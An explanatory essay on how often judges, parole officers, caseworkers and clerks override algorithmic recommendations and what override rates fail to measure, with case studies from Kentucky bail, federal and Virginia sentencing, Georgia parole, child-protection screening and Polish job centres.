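# How often people override algorithmic recommendations, and whether their overrides help

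## What an override rate counts and what it leaves out

Many decisions about people now start with an algorithm's recommendation. A pretrial officer scores a defendant, a bank scores a loan applicant, or hospital software flags a prescription, and then a judge, lender or doctor decides what to do. The algorithm may be a short list of weighted questions or a machine-learning model. The person usually has the final say and sometimes goes against the advice, which researchers call an override. How often people override, and whether they improve decisions when they do, bears on two conflicting hopes, that human judgment will catch algorithms' mistakes and that algorithms will correct human ones.

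Bail decisions make the parts of an override rate easy to see. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. Judge Megan Thornton could let him wait for his trial at home or set money bail, which he would have to pay to leave jail. She set it at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

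Kentucky has scored defendants for pretrial risk since 1976. The version used from March 2011 to July 2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions. Kentucky labelled scores of 0 to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and told judges the label but not the score. In June 2011 the legislature recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A defendant with a new charge while another case was pending (7 points), no verified local address (2), a prior misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) would score 13, which is moderate risk. A judge who set money bail for this defendant would be going against a recommendation. If the defendant had also once missed a court date on an old traffic charge, the extra point would make the label high risk, and the same decision would not go against any recommendation.

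A risk score is a number or category that expresses how likely an outcome is. A recommendation is the action a system advises, usually by applying a cut-off to a score. An override is any human decision that differs from the recommendation, whether harsher or more lenient. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the system gave a recommendation. Adherence means making the recommended decision, for whatever reason.

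### Predictions and recommendations

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) distinguishes predictions from recommendations, though people often call both "the algorithm". A prediction estimates what will happen. Turning it into a recommendation requires a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and many such mappings fit the same predictions. Some officials receive no algorithmic information, some receive only a prediction, some receive a prediction and a recommendation, and some must follow a rule that dictates the outcome. People can override a recommendation only if they receive one and are allowed to reject it.

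Between March and June 2011, Kentucky judges had risk scores but no recommendations. About 90 percent of cases were scored low or moderate risk, and judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those. The recommendations introduced in June advised release without money bail for these risk levels, so the judges' earlier decisions differed from that advice in the other 68 percent. This was not an override rate, because the judges had no recommendations to override. Most override statistics leave out how often people differ from advice they have not seen.

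The data don't determine how high a person's predicted chance of reoffending must be to count as a positive prediction. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether the cut-off should be 20 percent or 45 percent. A lower cut-off identifies more of the people who will reoffend but also mislabels more of those who will not, and choosing between missing the first group and mislabeling the second is a matter of values.

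The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in American courts, scores defendants from 1 to 6 on the likelihood of missing court and, separately, of a new arrest. According to the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the PSA, the scores by themselves recommend neither release nor detention. Local officials write a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release. The New Orleans grid assigns defendants one of five risk levels, each with its own advice on release and supervision, and a flag for violence moves a defendant up one level. APPR advises against including money bail in these grids, but many sites do. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore face different recommendations in neighbouring counties, and a judge who decided such cases the same way in both would have a different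 override rate in each.

### What goes into the fraction

Suppose Kentucky judges decide 1,000 cases, 900 of which carry a recommendation against money bail, and they set money bail in 450 of those 900. They have overridden the recommendation in 50 percent of the cases that had one, or 45 percent of all cases.

The gap is much wider for medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, depending on the study. An alert typically appears only after a doctor enters an order that triggers one of the software's rules. If 1,000 orders set off 50 alerts and doctors dismiss 45, they have overridden 90 percent of alerts, but only 4.5 percent of orders went ahead despite an alert. A court's override rate, by contrast, is calculated from a total that includes recommendations matching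 what the judge already had in mind. A 90 percent rate for alerts and a 20 percent rate in court therefore don't show that doctors are less willing than judges to follow recommendations.

Pooling harsher and more lenient overrides can be just as misleading. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, analysed 8,486 cases from a large county in the southeastern United States:

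| Recommendation | Cases | Judge decided otherwise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 6,619 | 3,635 released | 55% |
| Release | 1,867 | 352 detained | 19% |
| Both | 8,486 | 3,987 | 47% |

Bechtel and colleagues reserve "override" for the 352 harsher decisions and call the 3,635 lenient ones "underrides". Under that usage, the override rate across all cases is about 4 percent. Looking only at the 121 defendants with the highest score for missing court gives a rate of 30 percent. According to a footnote in the study, the county's matrix contained no recommendation to detain, and pretrial officers added that themselves. The 47 percent therefore measures how often judges disagreed with officers who had the scores, which is not the same as how often they disagreed with an algorithm.

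The override rate also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the officers had advised release in 78 percent of cases instead of 22, and judges had kept refusing each kind of advice at the same rate as before, the pooled rate would have dropped from 47 to about 27 percent. In practice the rates for each kind of advice would also change, because moving a cut-off changes which defendants fall on each side of it. For example, a judge might decide from her own reading of the files to set money bail for everyone who would score 10 or more on Kentucky's scale. She would override every recommendation for defendants who score 10 to 13 if the cut-off were between 13 and 14, but none if it were between 9 and 10, even though her decisions would be the same.

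Some overrides are never recorded as overrides, so they look like adherence in the data. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, many of them officers who prepare scores for judges. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the tool must write a short justification, and state guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15 percent of recommendations. Some officers get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without filing an override. One told Riley about going back into borderline assessments to "play with it and change it", meaning the answers on employment and drug history, to see whether the recommendation changed.

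### Two offices with the same rate

Even a complete and well-defined count has a deeper limitation. Imagine two offices that each handle 1,000 cases with the same tool.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working alone would disagree with the tool | 100 | 40 |
| Staff depart with the recommendation in view | 40 | 40 |
| Reported override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Disagreements dropped | 60 | 0 |

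Staff in office A gave up 60 of their 100 disagreements once they saw the recommendation, while staff in office B gave up none. The offices differ in deference, which is when a person follows a recommendation but would have decided otherwise without it. Deference can't be calculated from the 4 percent override rate.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the idea a formal shape. They define the reliance level as

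γ = Pr(a = y<sub>AI</sub> | y<sub>AI</sub> ≠ y<sub>H</sub>),

where a is the final decision, y<sub>AI</sub> the recommendation and y<sub>H</sub> the person's own judgment before seeing it. Cases in which the two agree from the start drop out, because there is no way to tell whom the person followed. Office A has a reliance level of 60/100, or 0.6, and office B of 0/40, or zero. (An alert that fires on an order already entered comes close to this design by accident, since the order reveals the doctor's first choice.)

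The definition requires a record of y<sub>H</sub>, the person's judgment before seeing the advice. Researchers can easily get one in a laboratory by having participants judge 20 defendants alone, then the same 20 with advice. But judges in court do not normally write down a provisional ruling before opening the risk report, and asking them to might make them less willing to change it.

The other route is to compare cases decided with the tool against cases decided without it. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a setting in which a judge receives a recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases, and writes D(1) for the judge's decision with it and D(0) for the decision without it. Nobody observes both for one defendant, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. The system has to compute a recommendation for every case and hide it in some, so that analysts can check how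 often judges agree with advice they never saw. In office A, agreement would be 90 percent in the hidden group and 96 percent in the other, a gap of 6 points, or 60 cases per 1,000. In office B, both figures would be 96 percent. Office A's gap is a net figure, so it would be the same if the advice led staff to drop 70 disagreements per 1,000 cases and add 10 new ones.

The override rate also leaves out whether office A's deference is a good thing. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows, in each case, whether it is better to rely on the person or the AI. People can fall short of that ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Even if sixty was the right number of disagreements for office A's staff to drop, they may have dropped some they should have kept.

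### Why a rate might be low

In Office B, staff reach the same conclusions as the tool on their own, so the low override rate reflects real agreement. A caseload of easy cases can produce the same low rate. If any competent person would release 95 of every 100 defendants, and the tool also recommends releasing them, staff will rarely override it, whatever they think of it. Breaking the rate down by score helps identify this effect, especially near the cut-off, where the tool's recommendation changes but the defendants barely differ. A comparison with cases decided without the tool then shows whether staff agree with the tool or defer to it.

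An override rate does not show why people defer. The recommendation may have changed their minds, or it may have made disagreeing harder. Override friction is the added effort, disapproval or exposure a person faces for departing from a recommendation. Virginia's written justifications and 15 percent guideline are examples. An officer who overrides the tool in 14 percent of cases may agree with it in the other 86 percent, or may be limiting overrides to stay within the guideline.

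McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the effect of a personal penalty for errors made against a recommendation. Let c₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court. A judge who weighs only those costs releases a defendant when the probability of a bad outcome is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). With costs of 1 and 3, that is 25 percent. If the judge also faces a penalty of 2 when a release goes wrong after the tool advised detention, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), about 17 percent. A judge who estimates a defendant's risk at 20 percent therefore releases the defendant if there is no recommendation, but jails them if the tool advises detention. Whatever the judge had noticed about this defendant no longer affects the decision, and McLaughlin and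 Spiess count that lost information as the main harm.

Hiding the recommendation removes both its persuasive effect and the penalty for overriding it, so a trial that only compares decisions with and without it cannot separate the two. Separating them requires varying the penalty while still showing the recommendation, for instance by dropping the demand for written reasons. Albright uses a related comparison from Kentucky, where a 2011 law attached recommendations to scores that judges already had.

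The penalty also falls more heavily on lenient decisions. As McKay points out, a bail mistake becomes visible only when the decision was lenient, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial. Fear of blame can therefore discourage lenient overrides and lead to harsh ones. One Virginia officer told Riley that they recommended against bond in rape cases whatever the tool advised, so that any release would be the judge's responsibility.

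### Why a rate might be high

*Learning from Disagreement* treats a dismissed alert as a record of something the clinician knows about the patient that is missing from the system, rather than as a symptom of fatigue or poor software, as is usual. Some overrides surely do reflect such knowledge, but it is an assumption that any particular one does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish facts available to a judge but not to a tool, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, though the two may feel the same to the judge.

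People may also override a tool because they care about something other than the outcome it predicts. Sentencing judges weigh retribution and deterrence. A pretrial officer told Riley that a homeless daily heroin user, if released, would end up "right back here or dead." The tool predicts rearrest and missed court dates, but the officer was trying to prevent an overdose, so it would be wrong to call her override a prediction error.

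The recommendations may also be poor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments whose AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A well-informed judge could reasonably disagree with tools of that quality in many cases. Even a more accurate tool can produce bad recommendations if its cut-off is badly placed.

The remaining possibility is that people decide out of habit, without considering the advice. The researcher Megan Stevenson described Kentucky judges to The Intercept (2020) as "going back to their prior ways".

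In experiments, researchers can mix wrong recommendations with right ones to distinguish people who have useful knowledge of a case from those who ignore the tool out of habit. People with useful knowledge should reject the wrong recommendations more often than the right ones, while people who ignore the tool will agree with it only when it matches what they would have done anyway. Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare judges in courts that assign cases almost at random, because those judges see similar defendants and differ mainly in how they decide. Researchers must then find out how the overridden cases ended, which is difficult because outcomes are visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions, such as release. This is known as the selective labels problem. It is harder still to tell from records whether someone overrode the tool to serve a goal it doesn't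 consider. Asking people for a forecast as well as a decision helps, because if an officer expects a defendant to appear in court but still recommends jail, something other than that forecast must have determined the recommendation.

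## Departures from sentencing guidelines since the 1980s

Federal judges in the United States have had a scored recommendation to consider at sentencing since 1987. The score comes from a printed manual, not software, but the judge is in much the same position as a Kentucky judge with a risk label. Someone adds up points, the total leads to an advised action, and the judge decides whether to take it. Few other records of people overriding a formula go back as far as the federal one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the manual, first released data on these decisions in 1988, according to its *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*.

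### From an offence to an advised range

Congress ordered the guidelines in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Crime had risen, and many people thought the older system of open-ended sentences had failed to "cure" offenders (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Act dropped rehabilitation as a goal of punishment, created the Commission and allowed appeals courts to review sentences.

The manual's central table has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record, and each of its 258 cells gives a range of months. Suppose a man robs a bank without a weapon and locks a teller in a storeroom, and a jury convicts him. Robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels and confining the teller adds 2 more, which makes 24. Five years earlier he finished a two-year prison sentence, which gives him 3 criminal history points and puts him in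 category II. The range for level 24 and category II is 57 to 71 months.

A sentence of 60 months would follow this advice, and one of 48 or 84 months would be a departure, which here means any sentence outside the advised range. In federal law, a departure is only a sentence outside the range for a reason the manual provides, and any other sentence outside the range is a variance.

The judge sentencing the robber can vary the sentence by 14 months without departing from the guidelines. A bail judge advised to release or detain has no such leeway, so equal adherence rates in the two courts would not mean that both judges had given up as much discretion.

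The levels also differ from the points on a pretrial score because they mostly reflect what the Commission thinks an offence deserves. A guilty plea usually takes off two or three levels as a matter of policy. A criminal record helps predict new offences, but it raises the range partly because the Commission considers repeat offenders more blameworthy. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether 57 months was the right sentence for a bank robbery. If a judge gives 48 months because she finds the added penalty for confining a victim too heavy, she disagrees with the Commission about punishment, and no later event will prove either of them wrong. Federal sentencing is therefore useful evidence of how officials treat a formula under different kinds of pressure, but it reveals little about whether their overrides make predictions more accurate.

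### What it cost to leave the range

The guidelines bound judges until 2005, but never completely, since the manual allowed departures for listed reasons. How safely a judge could use them depended on the appeal courts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on the Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2012) divides the years from 1996 to 2011 by four legal changes:

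- In *Koon* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to overturn a departure only if the judge had abused her discretion.
- In the PROTECT Act (2003), Congress restricted departures and told appeal courts to review them without any deference to the judge.
- In *Booker* (January 2005), the Supreme Court struck down the provisions that made the guidelines mandatory, because judges had been raising sentences on facts that no jury had found.
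- In *Gall* (December 2007), the Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges on sentences outside the range as well as inside it.

Overriding the guidelines therefore became harder in 2003 and easier in 2005 and 2007, while judges kept receiving ranges from the same kind of table. Comparing these periods comes close to showing whether judges followed the ranges because they found them persuasive or because they were under pressure to comply. Some obstacles to departing remained after *Booker*. Judges must still give written reasons for leaving the range, and *Rita* (2007) lets appeal courts presume that a sentence inside it is reasonable, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012) notes in its section on appeals.

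Judges went below the guideline range more often as the law made it easier to do so. For drug trafficking, firearms, fraud, illegal entry and child pornography, the 2012 report found that judges did this on their own initiative more often after *Booker* than under the PROTECT Act, and more often again after *Gall*. In two-thirds of districts, the differences in these rates between judges in the same district were smallest under the PROTECT Act and largest after *Gall*. The size of the reductions hardly changed, averaging about 40 percent below the bottom of the range in all four periods.

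The table combines data from the 2012 report, an earlier count by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and the annual figures in the Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. Federal fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Period | Sentences within the range |
|---|---|
| *Booker* to *Gall* (January 2005 to December 2007) | 61.3% |
| First ten months after *Gall* | 59.2% |
| *Gall* to September 2011 | 53.9% |
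| Fiscal year 2016 | 48.6% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 51.4% |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 41.9% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 51.5% |

Legal barriers to departing from the guidelines cannot explain all of the changes in adherence. Adherence fell by almost ten percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then recovered, without a ruling as significant as *Booker* to explain either change. Adherence also depends a great deal on the mix of cases. In 2025, immigration offences made up 38 percent of the caseload, and judges sentenced 70 percent of those defendants within the range, compared with 40 percent of all other defendants.

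### Who asks for the lower sentence

Nearly half of the sentences in fiscal year 2025 fell outside the range, but the prosecution had sought or agreed to many of them:

| Sentence in fiscal year 2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below it, with the prosecution's backing | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below it, without that backing | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above it | 3,139 | 4.8% |

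The second row includes 5,423 people who received a reduction for helping to investigate or prosecute someone else, and 4,012 who took part in an early disposition program, through which prosecutors resolve cases quickly. The manual provided for both. If the bank robber testifies against his partner and the prosecutor asks for 40 months, a judge who agrees goes outside the range but hardly overrules the guidelines. The override rate is 48.5 percent if every sentence outside the range is counted, and 23.4 percent if the reductions that prosecutors backed are left out. Even the lower rate slightly overstates how often judges acted alone, because prosecutors asked for some of the sentences above the range.

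The distinction can reverse a comparison between courts. In two districts on the Mexican border, the Western District of Texas and the Southern District of California, 76.4 percent and 27.4 percent of sentences respectively fell within the range. Most of this gap comes from early disposition reductions, which prosecutors offer and which accounted for 48.1 percent of the California sentences but only 0.1 percent of the Texas ones. Variances were about twice as common in Texas, at 21.0 percent against 10.3 percent in California.

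### The amendment of November 2025

Until 1 November 2025, federal judges followed three steps in sentencing: they calculated the guideline range, considered the departures that the manual allowed, and then weighed broader factors set by Congress, such as the defendant's history. On that date, the U.S. Sentencing Commission removed the second step and deleted most of the departure provisions. In the letter accompanying the new manual, the Commission (2025) stresses that judges may consider the same facts as before. An appendix preserves the deleted text.

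Judges had already largely stopped using the second step, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) gives as the reason for the change. Of the 12,282 reductions that judges made without the prosecution's backing in fiscal year 2025, only 933 were departures in the narrow legal sense.

Before the amendment, an early disposition reduction counted as a departure from the range. It now lowers the offence level before the judge looks up the range, so a defendant can receive the reduction and still count as sentenced within the range. In preliminary figures for October 2025 to March 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) puts 59.1 percent of sentences within the range, up from 51.5 percent in the previous fiscal year. Most of that rise comes from the change in how early disposition cases are counted. They make up 5.0 points of the 59.1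 percent, and without them the share is 54.1 percent. Immigration's share of the caseload also grew, from 38 to 41 percent.

### Whether the range itself moves sentences

None of these counts separates deference from agreement, since serious crimes would produce long sentences under any system.

Arithmetic mistakes can help show whether judges defer to the guidelines or would have chosen the same sentences anyway. In Maryland, where the guidelines are advisory, court staff and lawyers work out the recommended range on a worksheet. They sometimes get it wrong, so a judge may see a higher or lower range for the same crime. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) compared the ranges judges saw with the correct ranges. Sentences moved with the mistakes, so at least some adherence in Maryland was deference. The method works best if mistakes are roughly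 random, but complicated cases probably produce more of them. This makes the evidence weaker than a randomized trial's but much stronger than an adherence rate.

Making the range less binding might also let judges' biases affect sentences more. The 2012 report found that Black men received longer sentences than white men in similar cases, and that the gap was largest after *Gall*. The Commission warned against reading this as proof of discrimination, because a regression can adjust only for facts in the data.

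Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, could better isolate the judges' role because federal courts often assign cases at random. She also found that the gap between Black and white defendants widened after *Booker*. It was wider among judges appointed after the ruling, who had never sentenced under mandatory guidelines, than among judges appointed earlier. But prosecutors also began charging Black defendants more often with offences that carry long mandatory minimum sentences, so judges' overrides can't explain all of the widening.

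### A risk score inside Virginia's guidelines

Virginia's state courts have their own guidelines, and in 2002 the state added a risk score to them. Other states, including Pennsylvania, have since done the same in some form. Virginia had lengthened sentences for violent crime, which raised fears that its prisons would overflow, so legislators asked for a tool to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, whom judges could then divert. The score covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whom the guidelines would send to jail or prison, and it excludes anyone with a violent conviction. A low score adds a recommendation for diversion. Offenders facing jail can receive probation or a community sanction instead, and those facing prison can receive either of these or a shorter term in jail. Judges thus receive one recommendation based mostly on what the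 crime deserves and another based on the offender's chance of a new felony conviction within three years.

Judges rejected the tool's recommendations for diversion more often than not. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the defendants the tool recommended. The strictest judges diverted around 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Across all eligible defendants, the diversion rate was 34 percent before the tool was introduced and 33 percent afterward.

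The recommendation still changed what judges did, at least for defendants near the cut-off for diversion. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants on either side of it, who had nearly the same risk but different recommendations. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

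A second comparison measured how outcomes changed after adoption for eligible defendants, relative to defendants convicted in the same years who were never eligible. The later *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that the eligible group's incarceration rate rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to the other group's, with a standard error of 0.9, so the true effect could easily be zero. Reconvictions within three years did not fall either. Stevenson and Doleac reconcile the two comparisons by concluding that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and that these changes roughly cancelled out.

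Judges' overrides favored young defendants, who received sentences about 24 percent shorter than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. Youth raises the risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Adopting the score still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. They therefore suspect that earlier studies overestimated how often judges make prediction errors.

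The same comparison shows sentences about 15 percent longer for Black defendants, and no similar tradition would justify that. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool widened the racial gap statewide, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. The gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

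Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time, as happened with Kentucky's bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful, and the tool's low accuracy gives some support to that view. Its AUC was 0.579, well below the 0.64 to 0.73 of the pretrial instruments and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from much richer data reached only 0.591. The figures are low partly because the people scored were convicted of similar minor felonies, which makes them hard to rank. Still, a judge who set aside such a weak score gave up little information.

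Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the advised range, never lower it, yet sentences for sex offences became shorter on average. Judges had told Stevenson and Doleac that, like bail judges, they risked more blame for leniency than for severity. The researchers suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already favoured, but did not test this.

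Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that if judges had strictly followed the risk assessment for nonviolent offenders, incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences. The size of the reduction depends on what counts as diversion. In the appendix, incarceration falls by 19 percentage points if every low-risk defendant goes free, but by only 7 if those who would have gone to prison spend a year in jail instead, which Virginia also counts as diversion. Both figures depend on prosecutors charging and bargaining as before, and Yang's evidence from the federal courts gives some reason to doubt that they would.

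## Override counts in courts, child protection and employment offices

The median judge in Virginia rejected about 60 percent of the diversions that the state's risk score recommended. In Polish job centres, where clerks also had the final say over a computed result, staff at first changed fewer than one result in a hundred. The legal power to override a tool is evidently a poor predictor of how often people override it. Records from courts, parole, child protection and employment services suggest other factors that affect override rates, but part of the difference between their rates comes from what each set of records counts.

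### A sentencing tool that judges overlooked

Pennsylvania began giving its judges a risk assessment at sentencing in July 2020, but many of them never noticed it. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument adds up points for age, gender, prior convictions and type of offence, and places the defendant at low, typical or high risk of a new conviction. The judge sees neither the points nor the category. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", which advises the judge to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background. For typical-risk defendants, the box reads "NA". The reports were meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

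For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties. Only two said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Another judge could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so judges in general probably used it even less than those she interviewed.

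Researchers often explain this kind of behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms that comes from distrust. Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason here. A slight majority of the judges favoured risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, and most said they complied with the sentencing guidelines. She traces the tool's failure to the organisations around it:

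- Judges already had settled habits. Some ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never, depending largely on how useful they found their county's reports. None wanted to change.
- The state's sentencing commission had stripped the tool down. After more than 100 mostly hostile public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, it stopped showing judges the risk score and left them only the box. Over half of the judges told Pruss they would have preferred other information.
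- Word of the tool barely reached the courts. The commission had planned six months of training for 2020, and the pandemic derailed it. One judge was logged in to an online training session during the interview with Pruss.

Following the advice could also mean waiting 60 days or longer for a report, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to impose eight more weeks just because "some computer program said so."

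An override rate would be very misleading for these judges, because a judge who orders a report in every trial case would count as following every "Additional Information" box, and one who never orders reports would count as overriding them all, though neither reads the boxes. The commission's comparison of how often judges ordered reports before and after the tool arrived is more useful. The rate did not change in the way the tool's advice would have required. The pandemic disrupted the courts in the same months, which makes the comparison less reliable, but its result is consistent with what the judges said.

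### Release recommendations in New York City

Bail judges in New York City receive an assessment that can recommend release on recognizance (release on a promise to return to court). According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn followed that recommendation most often and judges in Staten Island least often. The tool and the state law are the same in each borough, so they cannot explain the difference. It might come from local custom or from the mix of cases that each borough's police and prosecutors bring.

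Judges were also more likely to follow a release recommendation when the defendant had no earlier warrants, no earlier convictions and a stable place to live. The assessment already accounts for criminal history and housing, so a judge who refuses release because of an old warrant is counting that warrant twice. Data Collaborative for Justice calls this overrating the risk factor, which is fair if the tool gives warrants roughly the right weight. If it gives them too little, some of these overrides would be corrections, and only the later conduct of released defendants could help distinguish corrections from overrating.

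### Parole officers in Georgia

In Georgia, a parolee's risk score, from 1 to 10, sets the advised level of supervision: standard for 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialized for 9 and 10. The parole officer may choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released between 2013 and 2015 and concentrated on 8,352 cases with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers overrode the advised level in 26 percent of these cases.

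| Advised level | Cases | Officer chose stricter | Officer chose more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,142 | 17% | |
| High | 4,492 | 13% | 21% |
| Specialized | 1,718 | | 18% |

Two cells are empty because no level is more lenient than standard supervision or stricter than specialized supervision. In total, officers made 941 stricter overrides and 1,254 more lenient ones. The study's summary table reverses these labels, but the labels used here match its breakdown by advised level and are the only ones consistent with the averages reported for the whole sample.

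Assamidanov and Powell also find that people whom officers moved to a stricter level through overrides were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on what else the regression adjusts for. Those moved to a more lenient level did about as well as those whose level officers left unchanged. The researchers conclude that officers know whom to watch more closely and whom they can safely watch less.

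The study's design doesn't support that much confidence. The paper reports that parolees were assigned to officers at random, which would have allowed a fair comparison between strict and lenient officers. But the regressions compare parolees whose supervision level an officer changed with parolees whose level stayed as advised, and officers did not choose at random whose level to change. Assamidanov and Powell reply that officers choose riskier people for strict supervision, so the true benefit should be even larger than the estimate. Their own figures give reason to doubt this. The people moved to a stricter level had more violent convictions, but they were about a year older than those left at the advised level and had fewer felony arrests (5.1 against 5.6) and fewer drug arrests (1.3 against 1.9). They may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officer did. The regressions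 adjust for the recorded differences, but there may be similar differences that weren't recorded.

The officers may also have been trying to prevent rare but grave crimes. They were more likely to choose strict supervision for men, people with violent offences and people under orders not to contact a victim. An officer worried about such crimes could reasonably choose strict supervision for someone with a modest chance of any new arrest. The study's outcome measure would barely show whether this worked, because it counts misdemeanour and felony arrests alike.

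### Calls about children

Child protection agencies use risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the Pennsylvania county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016. When a call reaches the hotline, the software searches the county's records for the people involved and gives a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. Call screeners and their supervisors then decide whether to investigate, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to drop a call with a very high score. Pruss cites a study in which Allegheny's screeners narrowed the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm alone would have produced, so they must have disagreed with some of its scores.

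Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, agreed to let researchers film them using a similar tool. It uses 460 pieces of information to score each child from 1 to 20. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of being removed from home within two years, compared with 35 percent for children with a score of 20. Teams of caseworkers met to discuss incoming reports and either closed each one or assigned it for investigation. In a randomised trial, the county showed the score to only some of the teams.

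In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. They found only two cases in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but passed over those in the middle. When a score clashed with their own view, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on a family's past or lacked context that they had. The caseworkers nevertheless accepted the idea of scoring families in principle.

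These transcripts come closer to measuring deference than any override count can, because the caseworkers said what they were thinking aloud. The two cases are a minimum, since a caseworker might silently change her opinion after seeing the score, and people who know they are on camera may take more care to give their own reasons. Only some of the teams had the score, so the rate among their cases is higher than two in 207.

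No override rate exists for Douglas County, as its tool gave a score without advising an action.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups entitled to different help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, profile I was for people likely to find work quickly and covered 2 to 5 percent of the unemployed. Profile II covered about two-thirds and gave access to most of the training, subsidies and other programmes. Profile III covered the remaining 30 percent or so, many of whom had a disability, chronic illness or addiction. Most centres had little to offer people in this group.

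The computer assigned each unemployed person a profile based on 24 items. Eight of these, including age, gender and time out of work, came from the registration file. A clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed answers, such as one of 22 obstacles to finding a job. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, and the totals determined the profile. The clerk could accept it without explanation or change it and give a justification. Unemployed people had no right to contest the result.

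*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports ministry data showing that clerks accepted 99.4 percent of profiles in the first six months. More than half of the clerks never made a change, and in 32 percent of offices no one did. Corrections later became somewhat more common but stayed below 4 percent.

The clerks did not think well of the tool, even though they left its results alone. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. It says clerks accepted the results mostly because they had no time to consider each decision in detail, but also because they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

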